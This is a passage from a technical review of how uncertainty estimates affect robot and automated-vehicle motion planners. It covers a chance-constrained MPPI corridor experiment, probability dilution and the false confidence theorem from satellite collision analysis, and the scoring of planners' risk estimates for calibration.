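*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, by Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, changes the uncertainty estimates directly. A simulated robot travelled 36 m along a featureless corridor 6 m wide while pedestrians walked along and across it. The robot's planner compared 400 possible two-second sequences of movements twenty times a second. It penalized collision risk and rejected sequences above a risk limit.

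The planner received estimates of the uncertainty in the pedestrians' future positions and in the robot's own position, which comes from localization. Serfling and colleagues made each estimate either overconfident or underconfident and ran every combination at least 100 times. The results in the densest of the three scenes were as follows:

| Pedestrian prediction | Localization | Runs that reached the goal | Average speed | Average estimated risk | Time steps in collision |
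|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 88% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 47% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 95% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 67% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

A time step counts as a collision if the centres of the robot and a pedestrian are less than 0.8 m apart, and a run can include collisions and still reach the goal. Three of the last four columns (speed, risk and collisions) are averages over successful runs only, so they exclude what happened in failed runs.

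With overconfident prediction, the estimated risk was more than 50 times too low. When localization was overconfident, underconfident prediction made the robot more careful, and it took 57 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 47 seconds when prediction was also overconfident.

Making localization underconfident as well halved the estimated risk. The robot sped up instead of becoming even more careful, and its success rate fell from 95% to 67%. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution.

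### Probability dilution

Probability dilution is a fall in the computed collision probability caused by greater uncertainty about where things are. In the earlier two-circle example, the predicted centres are 5 m apart, and a collision occurs if the actual centres are less than 2 m apart. We can see how dilution happens by changing only the standard deviation of the other vehicle's position in each direction.

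| Standard deviation | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.08% |
| 2 m | 3.3% |
| 3.5 m | 5.9% |
| 5 m | 4.8% |
| 10 m | 1.7% |
| 20 m | 0.48% |
| 50 m | 0.08% |

At first, more uncertainty raises the risk because the distribution spreads into the area where a collision would happen. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 3.5 m, the distribution spreads so thinly that less and less of it lies in that area. A planner with a 5% limit would reject this plan at 3.5 m and accept it at 5 m, although the only change is that the car has worse information.

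The effect of dilution depends on the planning rule. In the turning example, slowing gently was worthwhile when the collision probability was above about 0.011%. Dilution would push the probability below that value only if the standard deviation reached about 135 m. Planners with high risk limits are much more vulnerable to dilution.

The problem first attracted attention among people who decide whether a satellite should move to avoid another object. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, give the standard calculation. If R is the combined radius of the two objects and σ the standard deviation of their relative position in each direction, then the highest collision probability that the calculation can produce is

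$$P_{\max} = 1-e^{-R^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The computed collision probability is highest when the best estimate puts the objects on a direct collision course. If σ is ten times R, that maximum is 0.5%, so an analyst will always compute at least a 99.5% probability of safety. Balch and colleagues write that ratios of σ to R above ten are normal for satellites, whose positions are often uncertain by hundreds of metres.

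Lowering the alarm threshold helps less as σ grows relative to R. A NASA group treated probabilities above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch 91% of impending head-on collisions when σ is ten times R and 65% when it is twenty times R. Above about 34 times R, it would catch none, because the maximum probability is then below the threshold.

### The false confidence theorem

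Balch and colleagues trace dilution to a more general property of probability. Suppose a vehicle stands at a fixed but unknown point, and a noisy measurement of its position gives a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m. Whatever the measurement, the distribution assigns at most about 0.0016% probability to a 1 cm² square around the true position. It therefore assigns at least 99.998% to the false statement that the vehicle is outside the square.

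The false confidence theorem makes this precise. Let θ be the true value, and let Bel(A) be the probability that the analyst assigns to θ lying in a set A after seeing the data. For any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ but for which

$$\Pr\big(\text{Bel}(A)\ge 1-\alpha\big)\ge p$$

Some false statement will almost always receive a high probability. To prove this, Balch and colleagues choose a region around the truth so small that the distribution will almost never put more than α inside it. A is everything outside that region, so the statement that the truth lies in A is false. The theorem applies to continuous distributions whose density has a finite maximum, which include most of those used in practice.

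Such statements always exist, but they matter only when someone has to act on one. "The vehicle is not in this square centimetre" is harmless because no one has to act on it. Satellite operators do have to act on "The satellites will miss each other", which has the same form when the collision area is tiny compared with the uncertainty. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) therefore treats dilution as a special case of false confidence.

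Balch and colleagues conclude that probability is unsuitable for uncertainty that comes from poor data about a fixed fact. They would keep it for real variation, such as the direction of a thruster that fires at random, where a wider spread does make a collision less likely.

The theorem's conclusion is stronger than a driving planner needs. It describes what an analyst would believe after different measurements of one fixed true position, but calibration applies across many encounters with different true positions. If those positions were spread evenly over a wide area, about 0.5% of the encounters given a 0.5% collision probability would end in a collision, so the diluted probability would be calibrated.

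Vehicles are not spread evenly, however. The usual satellite calculation assumes a uniform distribution before the data arrive, which *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) calls "not a compelling choice" because analysts have already selected close approaches. Similarly, if an imprecise measurement puts an oncoming car anywhere within 20 m, a planner that spreads the probability evenly across road, fields and buildings alike will understate the chance that the car is on the road ahead.

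A low probability based on poor data also differs from the same probability based on good data, because with poor data the next sensor readings may show a much greater danger. A contingency planner can allow for this possibility.

Balch and colleagues propose a different rule for satellites. Operators would draw a region around each satellite that contains its true position with high confidence, and consider a manoeuvre whenever the regions come close enough to allow a collision. If the regions extend four standard deviations in three dimensions, manoeuvring every time would cap the long-run collision rate at 0.227% of encounters. Greater uncertainty enlarges the regions, so it can never make the rule less cautious. Shah and colleagues' planner uses essentially this rule for cars, so it is protected against dilution.

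But this rule also causes more false alarms. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* points out that these are often the greater concern for satellites, since collisions are very rare and frequent manoeuvres disrupt and shorten missions. A car that used the same rule would face the freezing robot problem.

### Was dilution the robot's problem?

Dilution probably occurred in the robot experiment. The formula for the underconfident predictor multiplies the variance of each pedestrian's position by 1.2 at every step. If the software did this at all 40 steps, the variance grew about 1,500-fold in two seconds. A starting standard deviation of 22 cm would have grown to more than 8 m, in a corridor 6 m wide.

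But inflated localization uncertainty reduced the success rate even more when prediction was overconfident, from 88% to 47%. The explanation that Serfling and colleagues give for the other pair of results doesn't fit this one well, because the predicted spread of the pedestrians' positions was narrow in both cases and the robot's average speed stayed at 0.80 m/s.

The planner's risk calculation may have contributed. According to the published formulas, it checked for overlap only within a rectangle around the sampled paths, with a 0.4 m margin that did not grow with localization uncertainty. When that uncertainty was large, the calculation left out some of the robot's possible positions because they lay outside the rectangle. This would lower the estimated risk regardless of the pedestrian predictor's output.

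The localization settings may also have changed the position estimate as well as its reported uncertainty. Serfling and colleagues adjusted the assumed motion noise in a program that tracks many guesses of the robot's position. Assuming more noise spreads those guesses out, which can make the estimate less accurate, especially in a corridor without landmarks. An ideal test would change only the uncertainty that the planner receives.

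Even the best setting understated the risk, estimating 1.6% when collisions occurred in 4.1% of time steps. Much of this gap could come from using different areas to define a collision. In the formulas, a predicted collision means that a pedestrian's centre falls within a square 0.8 m wide around the robot's centre. In the test, an actual collision meant that it fell within a circle 0.8 m in radius, which has about 3.1 times the area. The estimate could therefore have been too low by a factor of about three even with perfect inputs.

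The paper also gives two incompatible risk limits. Both use a threshold σ (not a standard deviation), which is set to 0.95. One formula requires the collision probability to be at most 1 − σ, or 5%. The other rejects a plan only if the probability exceeds σ, or 95%. If the software used the second, the limit would hardly ever have rejected a plan, and the robot's caution would have come almost entirely from the separate penalty for risk.

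A new planner that used localization uncertainty outperformed two others, but probably because of some other difference between the planners. In the densest scene, with default settings, the robot reached the goal in 78% of runs with the new planner, 50% with an earlier planner that estimated collision probabilities but ignored localization uncertainty, and 48% with one that didn't use collision probabilities. The new planner's success rate was higher still, at 88%, when both inputs were overconfident and it received almost no localization uncertainty.

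In the sparsest scene, all four combinations reached the goal in 98% to 99% of runs, so a developer who tested only there would have found no problem.

### Scoring a planner's risk estimates

Serfling and colleagues' most useful contribution is to score the planner's risk estimates against what happened. They log the estimated collision probability of the chosen action, record whether a collision followed, and calculate the Brier score and log loss. Research on chance constraints usually reports collisions and completed trips, which can't show whether a 5% limit on estimated risk corresponds to a 5% chance of collision.

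A constant forecast of the average collision rate provides a baseline for these scores. With underconfident prediction and overconfident localization, collisions occurred in 4.06% of time steps. Always forecasting 4.06% would give a log loss of about 0.170. The planner's was 0.127, so its estimates carried some information. When both inputs were overconfident, the planner's log loss was 1.04, compared with about 0.193 for a constant forecast. Its Brier score in that setting was 0.047, about the same as the 0.048 from always forecasting zero.

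*Beyond the Cube* (2026), a study of collisions between pieces of space debris, measures the share of collisions to which the software gave zero probability, and adds two further checks that suit small probabilities:

- The slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the predicted and observed frequencies. A slope of 1 means that the estimates are wrong by the same factor at every level, which a single multiplication can correct.
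- The time window. A forecast for the next interval has to be compared with events in that interval, and not with those in the one before.

A weakness of the robot experiment is that its scores cover only the next step, 0.05 seconds ahead, in which the robot can move at most 5 cm. At that range, the planner's output mostly indicates whether a collision is already under way. The scores leave out the later part of the two-second forecast, near the end of which the inflated pedestrian uncertainty had its largest effect.

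Longer forecasts are harder to score because the planner replaces its plan before the forecast period ends. Developers can save the abandoned plan and later check it against the recorded movements of other road users. This works best over the first second or two, before those road users would have reacted differently if the vehicle had followed the abandoned plan.

Selecting a plan introduces another bias. A planner that compares 400 candidate plans will tend to choose one whose risk it has underestimated, even if its estimates are right on average across all candidates. Developers therefore need to test calibration on the plans the planner chose.

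### Evidence from other simulations

Bouzidi and colleagues compared a planner that uses only the most likely future with a contingency planner that uses several. In 50 difficult nuPlan scenarios, the first collided in 13% and the second in 5%, averaged over six learned predictors. When both planners received perfect forecasts, which contain only one future, the rates were 12% and 2%. The planners must therefore differ in other ways that matter at least as much, so the gap does not directly measure the effect of hard classification. The sample was also small, with each scenario counting for two percentage points, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting.

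Planning for only the most likely future caused another problem in the same experiments. When two futures had similar probabilities, the most likely one could change from moment to moment. The single-future planner scored worst with AutoBot, the learned predictor whose forecasts fluctuated most, while the contingency planner was less affected by such changes. More accurate predictions often did not improve either planner's results.

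Better calibration helped in most of the tests in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026). The study retrained four pedestrian predictors so that the predicted regions contained the right share of actual positions, then used them to steer a simulated robot through recorded crowds. Across 16 combinations of predictor and dataset, the collision rate fell in ten, rose in five and stayed the same in one. The average fell from 15.3% to 12.6%. Large improvements in calibration usually helped, but three of the four predictors led to more collisions on the HOTEL dataset, where their calibration had improved only modestly. Retraining also changed the predicted positions, so calibration was not the only difference.

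Their planner contains a clear case of dilution. It estimates collision probability with the density-times-area shortcut that failed in the two-circle example, and sets a limit of 20%. With the radii they used, the estimate can't reach 20% once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.63 m, so the limit can't reject any position. A fixed minimum distance and a separate penalty for being near pedestrians still apply.

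Calibrating each module separately may not be enough. In *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, Baral (2026) simulated a robot that predicted an obstacle's position three seconds ahead from estimates of the obstacle's current position and velocity. Both estimates were calibrated, with standard deviations of 0.30 m and 0.20 m/s. If their errors are independent, the predicted position has a standard deviation of √(0.30² + (3 × 0.20)²), or 0.67 m. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the true standard deviation is 0.88 m. The robot collided in 39.7 of every 10,000 trials when the calculation treated the errors as independent, compared with 8.7 when it used the correct standard deviation.

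With a correlation of −0.9, the result reversed. The true standard deviation was 0.35 m, so assuming independence made the robot too cautious. It collided in 1.7 trials per 10,000, compared with 164 per 10,000 when it used the correct uncertainty. The planner allowed a 5% risk at each decision, and accurate estimates let the robot use more of that allowance and stop less often. Calibration helps a planner apply its risk limit accurately, but it does not correct a limit that is set too high. Baral found that about 250 joint measurements of the errors were usually enough to correct the combined uncertainty in this simple simulation.

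Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) came closer to a null result in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* They trained a simulated car to follow traffic while some vehicles temporarily disappeared from its view. One version received a signal identifying exactly which vehicles were missing. It braked less than the version without the signal and adjusted its distance to the situation, but it did not clearly travel farther and completed only a third of the mixed trials. The signal was more accurate than any real perception system could supply, so the difficulty was in learning to use it.

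A risk estimate can also help without being calibrated. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a monitor that estimated the collision risk of an end-to-end planner's chosen path and triggered braking when the risk was high. This reduced collisions in simulation, although the paper left calibration for later work. Unlike the expected-cost rule, which requires an actual probability, a fixed braking threshold requires only a score that ranks dangerous situations above safe ones.

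Tests of complete systems still tend to discard weak detections before planning begins. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared detectors in closed loop, using recorded drives from three regions, and gave the planners only detections that scored above a fixed threshold for each detector and class. Better detection helped one planner, PDM-Closed, complete more scenarios, mainly by reducing collisions. With perfect detections, PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of scenarios, but the other planner, Diffusion Planner, succeeded in only 56.8%, so its own errors limited how much better perception could help. Because the thresholds did not vary, the experiment did not measure how many collisions the discarded detections could have prevented.
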